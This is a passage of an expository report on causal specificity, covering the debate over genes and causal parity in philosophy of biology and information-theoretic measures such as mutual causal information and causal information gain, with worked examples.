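# Causal Specificity and Its Information-Theoretic Measures

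## Background: comparing causes, interventions and information

Causal specificity is the degree to which different states of a cause bring about different states of its effect. A common example, from the philosopher James Woodward, is a radio. What comes out of the speaker depends on both the power switch and the tuning dial. The dial has many positions, so a listener can use it to choose among dozens of stations, while the switch only turns the sound on or off. As Ferreira Ruiz (2021) explains in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, the switch affects whether a station comes in but has little influence on which one.

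Philosophers of biology took up causal specificity because they were already arguing about genes, and the argument seemed to depend on a difference in specificity between causes. Since 2015, some of them have measured specificity in bits.

### Causal selection

Every effect has more causes than anyone would include in an explanation. When a burning cigarette dropped in a forest starts a fire, people cite the cigarette and leave out the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed the oxygen just as much. Farrell (2025), in *Causal selection in context*, uses this old example to introduce the problem of causal selection: what justifies picking out a few causes as explanatory and treating the rest as background? Ross, in *Explanation in Biology* (2024), notes that these background causes stretch back in time to the Big Bang and down in scale to fundamental physics.

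John Stuart Mill denied that there was any "scientific ground for the distinction between the cause of a phenomenon and its conditions", and he called the habit of drawing it capricious. A century later, David Lewis called the practice invidious and declined to discuss its principles. Yet scientists' choices of which factor to call the cause look orderly. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, observes that these choices follow regular patterns, unlike the results of a lottery in which every causal factor has equal odds.

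Regularity alone doesn't refute Mill, since a whole profession can share a prejudice. An answer to him would have to name a property that the favoured causes have more of than the others, and that doesn't depend on who is asking. Farrell points out that if we say the cigarette triggers the fire while the oxygen only structures the setting for it, we still have to say what makes a cause a trigger in other cases. Specificity is one candidate for the property. Ross lists others, including stability (whether the relation between cause and effect holds up when background conditions change) and strength (how far the cause raises the probability of the effect).

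Hardly anyone thinks that investigators' interests are irrelevant to comparing causes. On Ross's view, investigators choose a goal, such as controlling a disease, and which causes serve that goal is then a matter of fact. Farrell replies that researchers in a field tend to seek the kind of explanation that their methods and past successes equip them to give, so their choice of goal already favours certain causes. That seems right, and it is a good reason for suspicion when a whole field favours one kind of cause. But it doesn't undermine Ross's claim that, once a goal is chosen, the facts determine which causes serve it. If a radio's dial gives finer control over the programme than its switch does, that is true whatever the listener's reason for using the radio.

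Causal selection, as Weber (2017) explains in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, mainly concerns causal regularities, where everyone already agrees on which factors are causes. It is therefore also different from the problem a court faces when two people shot at the same victim and only one bullet killed him, since the court is trying to determine what actually caused a single event.

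### Genes and the parity thesis

Most of the argument has been about how cells make RNA and protein. A gene is a stretch of DNA, which is a long chain of four kinds of base. In transcription, the enzyme RNA polymerase moves along the gene and builds an RNA chain whose bases are complementary to those of the DNA. In bacteria, this RNA serves directly as messenger RNA, whose sequence determines the order of the amino acids in a protein. In animals, plants and fungi, the first transcript usually contains non-coding stretches called introns, which splicing agents cut out to produce the finished messenger RNA. They can often cut the same transcript in several ways (alternative splicing), so that one gene yields several messenger RNAs.

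DNA does none of this by itself. The textbook chapter *Reading and organising the genome* explains that the core polymerase of the bacterium *E. coli* can transcribe DNA but cannot find the start of a gene until it binds another protein, the sigma factor. Still, biologists habitually say that the DNA determines the sequence of the RNA and refer to the enzyme as machinery.

Proponents of Developmental Systems Theory, an approach that opposes gene-centred accounts of development and evolution, object to this habit. Their parity thesis holds that genes have no privileged causal role among the factors of development. Ferreira Ruiz divides the thesis into three tenets: many factors cause any biological phenomenon, no single factor suffices for it, and no difference among the factors' causal roles is metaphysical. Almost everyone accepts the first two, which Stegmann (2012), in *Varieties of Parity*,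 calls interactionism and describes as the consensus of developmental biology. On a much stronger reading, genes and other factors do not differ at all in what they contribute. The developmentalists Griffiths and Knight dismissed that reading as a straw man in 1998.

The dispute is over the third tenet. Stegmann calls the contested position Millean parity because it applies Mill's doctrine to molecular genetics. On this view, a DNA template and an enzyme do different things, but both are causes, causes form a single category, and nothing in the world marks one as the real cause and the other as a mere condition. He finds a more radical version in the work of Lisa Gannett, who holds that practical interests alone decide which factor counts as the cause, including molecular geneticists' professional interest in genes. Developmentalists in general may not hold even the milder version. Farrell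 notes that Griffiths and Oyama, two leading developmentalists, have each responded to the Millean reading. In their own statements of the thesis, they target the dichotomy between genes and environment, which they regard as one possible way among others to divide up causes.

Millean parity does not follow from the fact that several causes are all necessary. Northcott, in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (2009), describes the usual argument that genes and many other molecules are causally on a par because a trait requires all of them. But a radio requires both its switch and its dial, and the switch cannot tune it. Stegmann raises the related worry that anyone who grants that DNA acts as a template and the enzyme as a catalyst seems to have already granted that the copy's sequence depends on the template, which makes it hard to say in what sense the two are equal. Waters,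 in *Causes that Make a Difference* (2007), argued on such grounds that genes do differ from the factors around them.

This gap in the argument does not prove the opposite conclusion. Splicing agents are a difficult case because they also affect which messenger RNA a cell ends up with. To determine whether DNA differs from them, and by how much, we need a way to compare causes, and we first need an account of what a cause is.

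### Setting a variable and observing it

The account that most participants in this debate share is Woodward's interventionism. It treats causes and effects as variables, such as the version of a gene or the colour of a guinea pig's coat, each with several possible values. In Ross's wording, X causes Y if intervening on X and changing it, in background conditions B, would lead to changes in Y. An intervention sets X from outside. It cuts X off from its usual causes and changes nothing else directly. The standard notation for it is do(X = x), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular, and in that notation X causes Y in conditions B if there are at least two settings x and x′ for which

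$$P(Y \mid do(X = x), B) \neq P(Y \mid do(X = x'), B).$$

The intervention does not have to be possible in practice. No one can move the moon, but its position still counts as a cause of the tides because we can use physics to predict how the tides would change if it moved.

Observing a variable is much easier than setting it, but observation alone may not show whether the variable is a cause. In a classic example that Ross uses, low air pressure both makes a barometer fall and brings storms, so the barometer predicts storms very well without causing any. To add some invented numbers, suppose the pressure is low on half of all days, the barometer tracks it perfectly, and a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. The probability of a storm is then 0.8 given an *observed* low reading and 0.1 given an observed high one.

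Now let someone open the case each morning and push the needle to "low". The needle no longer depends on the air. The pressure is still low on only half of those days, so

$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{reading} = \text{low})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45.$$

Pushing the needle to "high" also gives a 0.45 chance of a storm. No setting of the needle changes that chance, so the reading does not cause storms. Air pressure is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables vary together when neither acts on the other.

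This test is good for telling causes from non-causes, but it doesn't help rank the causes. A variable passes if switching between a single pair of its settings makes a difference to the effect. The radio's switch has one such pair, on and off, and the dial has many, so both count as causes of what the listener hears, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. DNA and RNA polymerase both count as causes of RNA for the same reason, since changing a base in the gene changes the RNA and disabling the enzyme prevents any RNA from being made. On this account, as Farrell notes, no effect has just one cause, and if causes explain their effects, they should all have an equal claim to appear in the explanation.

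Specifying the effect precisely excludes some irrelevant causes. Ross considers a guinea pig with a brown coat. The animal would be dead without oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why its coat is brown and not grey, so it is excluded once the question concerns the colours of living guinea pigs. The radio's switch is excluded in the same way if we ask only which station is playing on a radio that is already on. But this method, again, only includes or excludes causes. A DNA sequence and a splicing agent can both make a difference to *which* messenger RNA a cell produces, so both remain however carefully we word the question, and we still want to know which of them gives finer control.

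### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Finer control sounds like something one could count, and the usual unit comes from the theory of information that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain one is about the value of a variable X:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

For a fair coin this gives −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. A fair four-sided die has an entropy of 2 bits, and n equally likely values have an entropy of log₂ n bits. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are unequal. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads will usually be right. Entropy is therefore a property of a probability distribution, and the number of possible values sets only its upper limit.

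Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one learns the value of another variable Y:

$$H(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y)\, H(X \mid Y = y).$$

Mutual information is the amount by which learning Y has reduced the uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

In the fair coin example, let Y be the report of an honest witness who saw the coin land. The report leaves no uncertainty about X, so H(X | Y) = 0 and I(X; Y) = 1 bit. If the witness looked away and tossed a second coin to decide what to report, then H(X | Y) = 1 bit and I(X; Y) = 0.

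Suppose that nobody sees the four-sided die directly and that a faulty electronic display shows the result. Half the time it shows the true number, and half the time it shows the next one up, with 1 following 4. A display of "3" then means that the die shows 3 or 2, with equal probability. One bit of uncertainty remains whatever the display shows, so H(X | Y) = 1 bit and I(X; Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is half of the information in the roll.

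Suppose now that the display is still right half the time, but when it is wrong it shows any of the other three numbers with equal probability. A "3" then leaves all four faces possible, the 3 with probability ½ and each of the others with probability 1/6. The remaining uncertainty is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 6, or about 1.79 bits, and the mutual information falls to about 0.21 bits. The two displays are right equally often, but the earlier one carries nearly five times as much information. Mutual information depends on the whole pattern of which readings go with which faces, so a display that always showed the next number up would carry the full 2 bits even though it was never right.

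Mutual information is not a suitable measure of causation by itself. It is symmetric, meaning that I(X; Y) always equals I(Y; X), so the display carries as much information about the die as the die carries about the display, although only the die affects the other. It also does not distinguish causation from confounding. With the numbers above, observed barometer readings carry about 0.40 bits of information about storms, but the figure is zero if someone sets the needle by hand, whatever mixture of "low" and "high" they choose. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) therefore bases its measure on values of the cause that are set by intervention.

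## Waters and Woodward on specific causes

Waters and Woodward described specific causes in words several years before anyone measured specificity in bits, and the later measures are attempts to make their descriptions exact. To answer Mill, Waters proposed that biologists favour the causes that actually vary, and that where several causes vary, DNA stands out because it is so specific.

### Potential and actual difference makers

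Baxter (2015), in *Engineering Novel Proteins with Orthogonal tRNA*, explains what Waters means by an actual difference maker with the example of ten identical set mousetraps, only one of which snaps. The trap needed its spring and bait to snap, but all ten traps have the same spring and bait, so neither explains why only one snapped. The actual difference maker is a passing mouse. The spring is only a potential difference maker, since it would make a difference if it varied, but it doesn't vary among these traps.

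Waters builds the distinction on Woodward's account of causation and always applies it to a particular population. In Weber's version, X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if X causes Y, Y actually varies there, the relation between them holds across whatever else varies, and the variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y. The last condition has three parts. Members with the same value of X must have the same value of Y. Intervening to give every member a value of X that one of them already has must remove the differences in Y. And giving some members a value of any other variable Z that another member already has must not change Y. A cause that explains only part of the variation is *an* actual difference maker.

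Waters's model case comes from classical genetics. Researchers studying eye colour in fruit flies bred stocks that were uniform in every relevant respect except for one gene. Some flies in a stock might have red eyes and others purple, depending on which version of the gene they carry. If every fly had the same version, all the eyes would be the same colour. Swapping the food of two flies would not change their eye colour, because they eat the same food. The gene is the actual difference maker for eye colour in this stock, although food and many other genes are also causes of it.

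Waters then applies the idea to a bacterial cell, where the population is the RNA molecules the cell makes. Their sequences differ, and so do their DNA templates. The RNA polymerase is the same throughout, so swapping one copy of the enzyme for another would not change any sequence. Disabling the enzyme would stop transcription, but no polymerase in this population is disabled. Waters concludes that in bacteria, DNA is the actual difference maker for RNA sequence, and messenger RNA is the actual difference maker for protein sequence.

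Weber (2006), in *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity*, finds the same structure in an experiment that Francis Crick considered the most telling evidence that nucleic acids determine protein sequences. Tobacco mosaic virus consists of RNA inside a protein coat. Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat combined the RNA of a strain called HR with coat protein from other strains. An antiserum against HR protein did not affect these hybrids, which had no HR protein in their coats. When he infected plants with the hybrids, the antiserum did act on the virus particles that the plants produced, and the new coats resembled HR coats in their amino acid composition. So the RNA had determined the new coats, and the old coats had made no difference. Each variable in this experiment has only two values, HR and not HR, so a cause can be the actual difference maker without giving fine control.

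### Northcott's objection

Northcott, in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, reconstructs Waters's case against parity from four premises:

1. Once someone has specified an actual difference in a given population, the facts alone settle which causes are its actual difference makers.
2. To specify an actual difference in a population is only to specify an effect.
3. Our interests help to decide which effect we ask about, but they don't thereby decide what causes it.
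4. The line between actual difference makers and other causes often matches the line between "the" cause and the background conditions.

Premises 1 to 3 are meant to show that whether something is an actual difference maker is a matter of fact. Together with premise 4, they would imply that the parity thesis often fails.

Northcott accepts everything except premise 2. He argues that choosing a population also limits the values the causes can take. For example, a fly's eye colour may depend on whether a certain protein is available later in its development. A fly without the protein would have had different eyes, but every fly in the stock has it, so the gene counts as an actual difference maker and the protein does not. On a theory like Woodward's, a causal claim is always about some range of values of the cause. Whoever chooses the population therefore chooses part of the cause as well as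 the effect, so interests do affect the result.

This objection seems right, especially for the laboratory flies, because the breeders removed the other variation on purpose. In a stock where every fly had the same version of the gene and only some had the protein, the protein would be the actual difference maker. The objection is weaker for the bacterial cell, since nobody arranged for its polymerases to be alike. But we could still choose a population in which an antibiotic has blocked the polymerase in some cells, and then the state of the polymerase would account for whether a cell makes any RNA. Waters can therefore claim only that, relative to a given population, it is a fact that one cause accounts for the differences and another does not, which a defender of parity can accept.

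In other cases, nothing varies. Matthaei and Nirenberg gave a cell extract an artificial RNA containing only the base uracil, in an experiment that opened the way to deciphering the genetic code. The precursors of red blood cells make only haemoglobin. Weber points out that nucleic acids are not actual difference makers in either case, although biologists describe their role there just as they do elsewhere. Waters can reply that if all cells were like this, nobody would have thought that genes had a special role. That may be true as an account of how biologists came to their view of genes, but it doesn't explain what is special about the RNA in Matthaei and Nirenberg's extract.

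### The eukaryotic cell

In animals, plants and fungi, DNA is one of several actual difference makers. Splicing agents also vary, and the cells contain several kinds of RNA polymerase. Waters acknowledges this and appeals to specificity, writing that changes in a DNA sequence would change the RNA sequence "in many different and very specific ways".

Critics took Waters to mean that DNA is the *only* causally specific actual difference maker for a cell's products, and objected that it isn't. According to *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, some of the objections to Waters's account and its rivals are misdirected. On Woodward's narrower reading, DNA is the specific actual difference maker for the RNA that a cell *first* makes, before splicing, while splicing agents are also specific causes of the finished RNA. If Waters meant this, finding another specific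 cause doesn't refute him, but it raises the question of how much more specific DNA is than that cause.

Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz have a more far-reaching objection, which Farrell examines in *Causal selection in context*. They argue that the specificity of a gene product is distributed across several factors. A cell determines which products it makes by combining regulatory DNA, regulatory proteins and environmental signals, and it doesn't normally alter the bases of a gene to do so. Farrell replies that they treat specificity as a feature of the product and look for its sources, whereas Waters treats it as a relation between one cause and one effect. A regulatory protein can be an indispensable part of a combination and still have only two states, present and absent. Griffiths and Stotz therefore haven't shown that each factor is a specific cause in Waters's sense. But Farrell thinks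 they have shown that cells seldom use the fine control that DNA sequence offers, which is awkward for an account based on actual variation.

Weber's remedy, in 2006, was to treat specificity as a matter of degree. A eukaryotic cell typically has three kinds of RNA polymerase, so that variable has three values, and its effect on a given gene has two (transcribed or not). Splicing agents are more specific because they can produce many different proteins from one gene. Chemical modifications of chromatin (the DNA together with the proteins that package it) may be more specific still. DNA and RNA sequences are far more specific than any of these. Weber offered this ranking as a middle ground in which DNA differs greatly from the rest of the cell but has no unique causal property.

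### Lewis on influence

Waters adapted his idea of specificity from David Lewis, who had developed it to solve a different problem. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) was trying to say what makes one event a cause of another. The simple definition, that C causes E if E would not have happened without C, misses causes that have a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw shatters the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later.

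Lewis's solution was to consider when and how the effect happens, as well as whether it happens. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. In another of Lewis's cases, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the senior officer. The soldiers would still have advanced if either man had kept quiet. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, and if the sergeant had done so, they would have advanced anyway.

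Lewis therefore considers a substantial range of slightly different versions of C (C₁, C₂ and so on). C *influences* E if each of these would have been followed by a corresponding version of E, and at least some of those versions of E differ. He adds that influence comes in degrees, "in a rough and multidimensional way", depending on how many versions of C there are, how varied they are, and how much the resulting versions of E differ.

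Critics have argued that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. This doesn't affect Woodward's use of the idea, because he already has a definition of causation and uses influence only to compare causes. Woodward (2006) pointed out that influence covers more than whether the effect occurs if the cause does. In 2010 he restated the idea in terms of variables and dropped the requirement that alterations to the cause be small, so any possible state of the cause can count.

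### Woodward's condition INF

Woodward calls his version INF, and it defines what this report calls fine-grained influence. INF concerns a cause C, an effect E and a mapping F that assigns states of E to states of C. A radio dial with four positions, each bringing in a different one of four stations, satisfies INF perfectly if we count four as many. In the table, numbers are dial positions and letters are stations, and each mapping violates one of the four main clauses and satisfies the other three.

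| Clause of INF | A mapping that violates it | Result for the listener |
|---|---|---|
| C and E have many states | on → a; off → b | There are only two options |
| Each state of C leads to a unique state of E | 1 → a or b; 2 → c or d; 3 → e or f; 4 → g or h | Choosing a position doesn't settle the station |
| Not too many states of C lead to the same state of E | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 → a; 6 → b; 7 → c; 8 → d | Most positions do the same thing |
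| Some state of C leads to most states of E | 1 → a; 2 → b; 3 → c; 4 → d, with twenty stations on the air | Sixteen stations are out of reach |

The last clause means that most states of E have at least one state of C that leads to them, not that a single state of C leads to most of them. INF also requires F to describe what would happen under interventions, so the relation between a barometer's reading and the weather doesn't satisfy it. Finally, the time and place of the effect must depend on the time and place of the cause, as when the station changes depends on when someone turns the dial.

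Weber applies INF to the stages of gene expression. The mapping from DNA to the first transcript is one-to-one, because each base pairs with one other. Several messenger RNA sequences can produce the same protein, because different codons (groups of three bases) can stand for the same amino acid. CCC and CCA, for example, both stand for proline. This overlap lowers the specificity a little. But the mapping from the first transcript of a eukaryotic gene to the finished messenger RNA is often not a function, because alternative splicing can produce different messenger RNAs from the same transcript.

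INF can apply to causes other than genes. Farrell describes experiments in which the ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea exposed wood frog tadpoles to finely graded levels of danger from predators, and the tadpoles' body measurements changed in correspondingly fine steps. By contrast, Farrell treats both the Huntington's disease mutation and the disease itself as simply present or absent, so this textbook genetic cause has hardly any fine-grained influence. That result depends on the choice of variables, though. The mutation is an expanded run of repeated bases, and longer runs tend to cause earlier onset, so the length of the run has a finer influence on the age of onset than the presence of the mutation has on the presence of the disease.

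Transfer RNA (tRNA), which brings amino acids to a growing protein, poses a further difficulty. Each kind of tRNA recognises a particular codon and carries a particular amino acid. If we held the messenger RNA fixed and changed which amino acid went with which codon, we could produce a huge range of proteins. Weber concludes that tRNA satisfies INF to a very high degree, and that INF alone is too permissive to single out DNA and messenger RNA.

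Waters's distinction can exclude tRNA, since the matching of codons to amino acids hardly varies in living cells. But Baxter points out that biologists have been interested in changing this matching. In 2000 Peter Schultz and colleagues engineered tRNA that inserts a non-standard amino acid at a codon that would normally end the protein. The engineered tRNA is now an actual difference maker, but only because researchers took an interest in it while it was still a potential one.

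### One cause for one effect

Biologists also call an enzyme specific when it acts on only one kind of molecule, and an antibody specific when it binds only one target. They mean that the cause has only one kind of effect, and often also that the effect has only that cause. Woodward treats this as a separate notion of specificity. The antiserum in Fraenkel-Conrat's experiment was specific in this sense. It reacted with the coat of the HR strain but not with the coats of the others, so he could use it to tell which coat the new particles had.

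Smoking illustrates how the ideal of one cause for one effect differs from INF. The amount a person smokes can have a graded effect on their risk of lung cancer, which is a kind of fine-grained influence. But smoking is far from the one-to-one ideal, because it also causes many other diseases and lung cancer has other causes. A light switch that controls only one lamp, and is that lamp's only control, comes close to the ideal, but its influence is not fine-grained because it has only two states.

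We can compare the two notions formally by treating "which antibody is present" as one variable and "which target becomes bound" as another. One-to-one specificity then means that each state of the cause goes with exactly one state of the effect, and vice versa. This translation leaves out part of what biologists mean, because two variables can match perfectly even if the cause also affects a third. For example, an antibody might pair perfectly with its target among the molecules in a test and still bind something else in the body.

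The two notions can also favour different causes. A dial with a hundred positions that brings in sixty stations has much fine-grained influence, but it is not one-to-one, because some stations must come in at more than one position. A dial with two positions for two stations is one-to-one. The first dial is better for someone who wants a wide choice of stations, while the second is better for inferring the dial's position from the station that is playing.

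### Stability, proportionality and invariance

Woodward distinguishes specificity from proportionality and from stability, which is how well a causal relation continues to hold when background conditions change. In phenylketonuria, mutations in the PAH gene leave the body unable to break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. On an ordinary diet, this leads to severe cognitive impairment, but restricting phenylalanine can largely prevent it. The relation between the mutation and the impairment is therefore unstable under changes of diet. A relation can be specific without being very stable. For example, each position on a radio dial may bring in a different station in one city but mostly static in the next.

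Proportionality requires a description of the cause to contain the detail that matters to the effect and no more. A well-known example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, "scarlet" is too narrow a description of the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Proportionality is closely related to INF. Distinguishing scarlet from crimson gives the cause two states that lead to the same effect, which makes INF less well satisfied. INF is also less well satisfied if the effect has states that no state of the cause leads to, and Woodward counts this as a failure of proportionality too.

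Weber had argued in 2006 that specificity is a special kind of *invariance* rather than something new. A generalisation is invariant, in Woodward's sense, if it continues to hold under some interventions on its cause. If a function f maps a finite set of discrete values x₁, …, xₙ of X to the corresponding y₁, …, yₙ, and this relation is invariant, then setting X to x₁ would bring about y₁, setting it to x₂ would bring about y₂, and so on. Weber observed that this is the pattern Lewis described. Even a two-position switch fits it minimally, and Weber saw no principled number of values at which specificity begins, so he concluded that specificity comes in degrees.

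In 2010, Woodward rejected Weber's claim that specificity is just invariance between discrete variables. Such a relation can be invariant even if many causes lead to the same effect or many effects can't be produced. It can also involve only two values, or violate the ideal of one cause for one effect. Woodward thought Weber's condition had more to do with stability. His objection works well against the general claim but less well against Weber's worked example, which pairs each xᵢ with its own yᵢ. If the y's are all different, this pairing already excludes overlap and unreachable effects. But then much of the specificity comes from the pairing, and invariance alone isn't enough.

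By 2017 Weber was using INF himself and had distinguished two ways a relation can be more specific. It can connect more states, or it can come closer to a one-to-one mapping. INF includes no rule for weighing one against the other. A radio dial with a hundred positions that sometimes slips to a neighbouring station connects more states than a ten-position dial that always brings in the right station, but its mapping is further from one-to-one. Woodward's terms "many", "not too many" and "most" don't settle which dial gives the listener more control.

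## Specificity as mutual information under interventions

In 2015, Griffiths, Stotz and four colleagues replaced Woodward's "many" and "most" with a number. *Measuring Causal Specificity* defines the specificity of a cause C for an effect E as the mutual information between the values to which someone sets C and the values of E that result. The more specific a cause is, the more we learn about its effect when we find out how someone has set it. This quantity, the mutual causal information, is

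$$I(E; do(C)) = H(E) - H(E \mid do(C)).$$

The last term is the conditional entropy of E given the setting of C:

$$H(E \mid do(C)) = \sum_c p(do(C = c))\, H(E \mid do(C = c)).$$

H(E) is the uncertainty about E of someone who knows that an experimenter has set C, and how probable each setting was, but not which setting the experimenter chose. Subtracting the average uncertainty that remains once the setting is known gives the specificity, which is how much learning the setting reduces uncertainty about E on average, in bits. Both terms depend on how probable each setting is, so specificity is well defined only once we choose those probabilities. In the examples that follow, all settings are equally likely unless stated otherwise.

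We can use this formula to compare a hundred-position radio dial that sometimes slips with a ten-position dial that never does. Each dial has one station per position. The hundred-position dial is circular, so every position has two neighbours, and it brings in the right station 80% of the time and each neighbouring station 10% of the time. All hundred stations are equally likely overall, so H(E) = log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Knowing the position leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so the dial's specificity is 5.72 bits. The ten-position dial leaves no uncertainty, but its H(E) is only log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the hundred-position dial is more specific despite its slipping. The two would be equally specific if each position on the hundred-position dial brought in any of ten stations with equal probability.

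This weighting of range against reliability comes from Shannon's formula, not from Woodward's account of control. A listener who wants only one station, and can get it on the ten-position dial, has good reason to prefer that dial regardless of the scores.

### Four small mappings

Four small mappings between a cause and an effect show what each entropy contributes. If a setting of the cause can lead to either of two effects, both are equally likely.

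| Mapping | Example | H(E) | H(E \| do(C)) | I(E; do(C)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | c₁ → e₁; c₂ → e₂ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| No dependence | c₁ → e₁ or e₂; c₂ → e₁ or e₂ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One cause value with several effects | c₁ → e₁ or e₂; c₂ → e₃ or e₄ | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Several cause values with one effect | c₁ or c₂ → e₁; c₃ or c₄ → e₂ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

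H(E) measures how varied the effects are over the whole series of interventions. Effects can vary without C controlling them. In the mapping with no dependence, the effects vary as much as in the one-to-one mapping, but their distribution is the same whatever we do to C. Subtracting H(E | do(C)) from H(E) therefore gives zero for this mapping.

In the mapping where each cause value has two possible effects, there are four effects in all, so H(E) is 2 bits. One of those bits is noise, because choosing c₁ ensures that the effect is e₁ or e₂ but doesn't determine which. The subtraction removes that bit and leaves the one we control, which is whether the effect is in {e₁, e₂} or {e₃, e₄}.

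The mapping with several cause values for one effect contains no noise, so its mutual information equals H(E), which is 1 bit. Four settings could carry 2 bits, but c₁ and c₂ produce one effect, and c₃ and c₄ produce the other. In each of the three mappings that score 1 bit, then, setting the cause amounts to choosing between two equally likely options, where an option may be a single effect or a pair of effects that no other setting produces.

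The same calculation works for mappings that violate the clauses of INF one at a time. A perfect dial with four positions and four stations scores 2 bits. An on–off switch scores 1 bit because it offers too few options, and a dial on which five of the eight positions bring in the same station scores about 1.55 bits because of the overlap. But a dial with four positions, each of which brings in one of two stations at random, scores 3 − 1 = 2 bits if no two positions share a station. A four-position dial that reaches only four of twenty stations also scores 2 bits, since stations that never come in have a probability of zero and add nothing to H(E). So violating a clause of INF doesn't always lower the score, and some mappings that are far from one-to-one score the same as a one-to-one mapping. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that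 attempts to formalise specificity with information theory have mostly captured only one of its two senses, and he offers a separate measure for the other.

Working in bits has the advantage that the effect doesn't need a numerical scale. The average causal effect, a common measure of causal strength, is the change in the mean of the effect when we switch the cause from one value to another, so it can't be used for effects such as RNA sequences, which have no mean. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) point out in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that it can also miss an influence when the effect does have a mean. For example, suppose a slot machine has two settings, which we choose with equal probability. One always pays 5 coins, and the other pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The mean is 5 coins on both settings, so the average causal effect is zero. But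 H(E) is 1.5 bits and only 0.5 bits remain once we know the setting, so the setting carries 1 bit of information about the payout.

### Where the direction comes from

Mutual information is symmetric, even under an intervention. If each position of a radio dial plays a different station and someone turns the dial to a random position, we can infer the position from the station as well as the station from the position. The direction comes from our choice of which variable to set, so I(E; do(C)) and I(C; do(E)) describe different experiments and can differ. To find I(E; do(C)), we set the dial position C and listen for the station E. To find I(C; do(E)), we would have to set the sound, perhaps by feeding recordings of different stations straight into the speaker, and then look at the dial. The dial would stay where it was, so I(C; do(E)) = 0.

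Setting the cause also removes the effect of confounders, as it did with the barometer. In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville illustrate this with an imaginary organism that responds to an environmental cue. The cue is present 20% of the time. Whenever it is present, one part of the organism turns on two internal signals. One signal reaches another part, which then produces a certain behaviour, and the other has no effect.

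The dead-end signal and the connected signal both match the behaviour perfectly, so observing either one provides all the information there is about the behaviour, roughly 0.72 bits. If an experimenter instead sets each signal by hand, turning it on 20% of the time, the connected signal still carries 0.72 bits about the behaviour, but the dead-end signal carries none. Calcott and his co-authors were responding to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who had measured the information in signals from observed probabilities alone. They still see a use for his measure. A predator that could detect the dead-end signal could predict the behaviour from it, and the observed figure is the right one for explaining the predator's success, although it doesn't identify which signal makes the organism act.

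This way of measuring causes has several origins. Hope and Korb (2005) used information theory to define a metric of causal power for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. Earlier metrics applied only to restricted kinds of network, such as those in which effects are weighted sums of their causes. *A New Causal Power Theory* (Korb, Nyberg and Hope, 2011) developed the approach further. The 2015 paper on specificity doesn't cite this work, so the two groups seem to have arrived at the idea independently. Calcott and colleagues later acknowledged that Korb's group had anticipated it.

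The 2015 paper cites *Information flows in causal networks* (2008), in which Ay and Polani wanted to measure the strength of a causal effect. Two variables are causally independent if intervening on one makes no difference to the other, and Ay and Polani defined "information flow" as a departure from this independence. Griffiths and his colleagues added the connection to Woodward's notion of specificity and to the dispute about genes.

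### Uncertainty before and during the interventions

The term H(E) in the definition is ambiguous. It can mean the uncertainty about the effect before anyone intervenes, when C still depends on its usual causes. Or it can mean the uncertainty about the effect while someone is setting C. In that case, we find the overall probability of each value of E by averaging over the settings,

$$p_{\text{mix}}(e) = \sum_c p(do(C = c))\, p(e \mid do(C = c)),$$

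and then take the entropy of that mixture. Let H_before(E) stand for the entropy when nobody intervenes and H_mix(E) for the entropy of the mixture.

In *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023) call H(E | do(C)) the causal entropy and define the *causal information gain* as H_before(E) − H(E | do(C)), where H_before(E) is the entropy of E before any intervention. They want to help people choose which variable to act on. In their example, an ice-cream shop has low, medium or high daily sales. Warm weather and advertising each raise sales by one level, and warm weather also makes people wear shorts. The number of people in shorts carries 0.56 bits of information about sales, while advertising carries only 0.41 bits, so an owner who relied on ordinary mutual information would try to increase sales by getting people into shorts.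 The causal information gain is zero for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so an owner who used it would correctly choose to advertise.

For advertising, the mutual causal information is also 0.41 bits, provided that the interventions keep to the shop's usual habit of advertising on one day in four. The two quantities always agree when the interventions reproduce the natural frequencies of the cause and no confounder links it to the effect. Otherwise they can differ, because

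$$\text{causal information gain} = I(E; do(C)) - \big(H_{\text{mix}}(E) - H_{\text{before}}(E)\big),$$

if we calculate I(E; do(C)) from the mixture. The term in brackets is the extra uncertainty that arises from setting C in this way instead of leaving it alone. If it is large enough, the gain is negative.

A staircase lamp with two switches can have a negative gain. Let U and C be the positions of the switches, each 0 or 1. The lamp is on (E = 1) if the positions differ and off (E = 0) if they match, so E = C XOR U. Suppose a fair coin toss determines U, and a rod joins the switches so that C always equals U. The lamp is then always off, so H_before(E) = 0.

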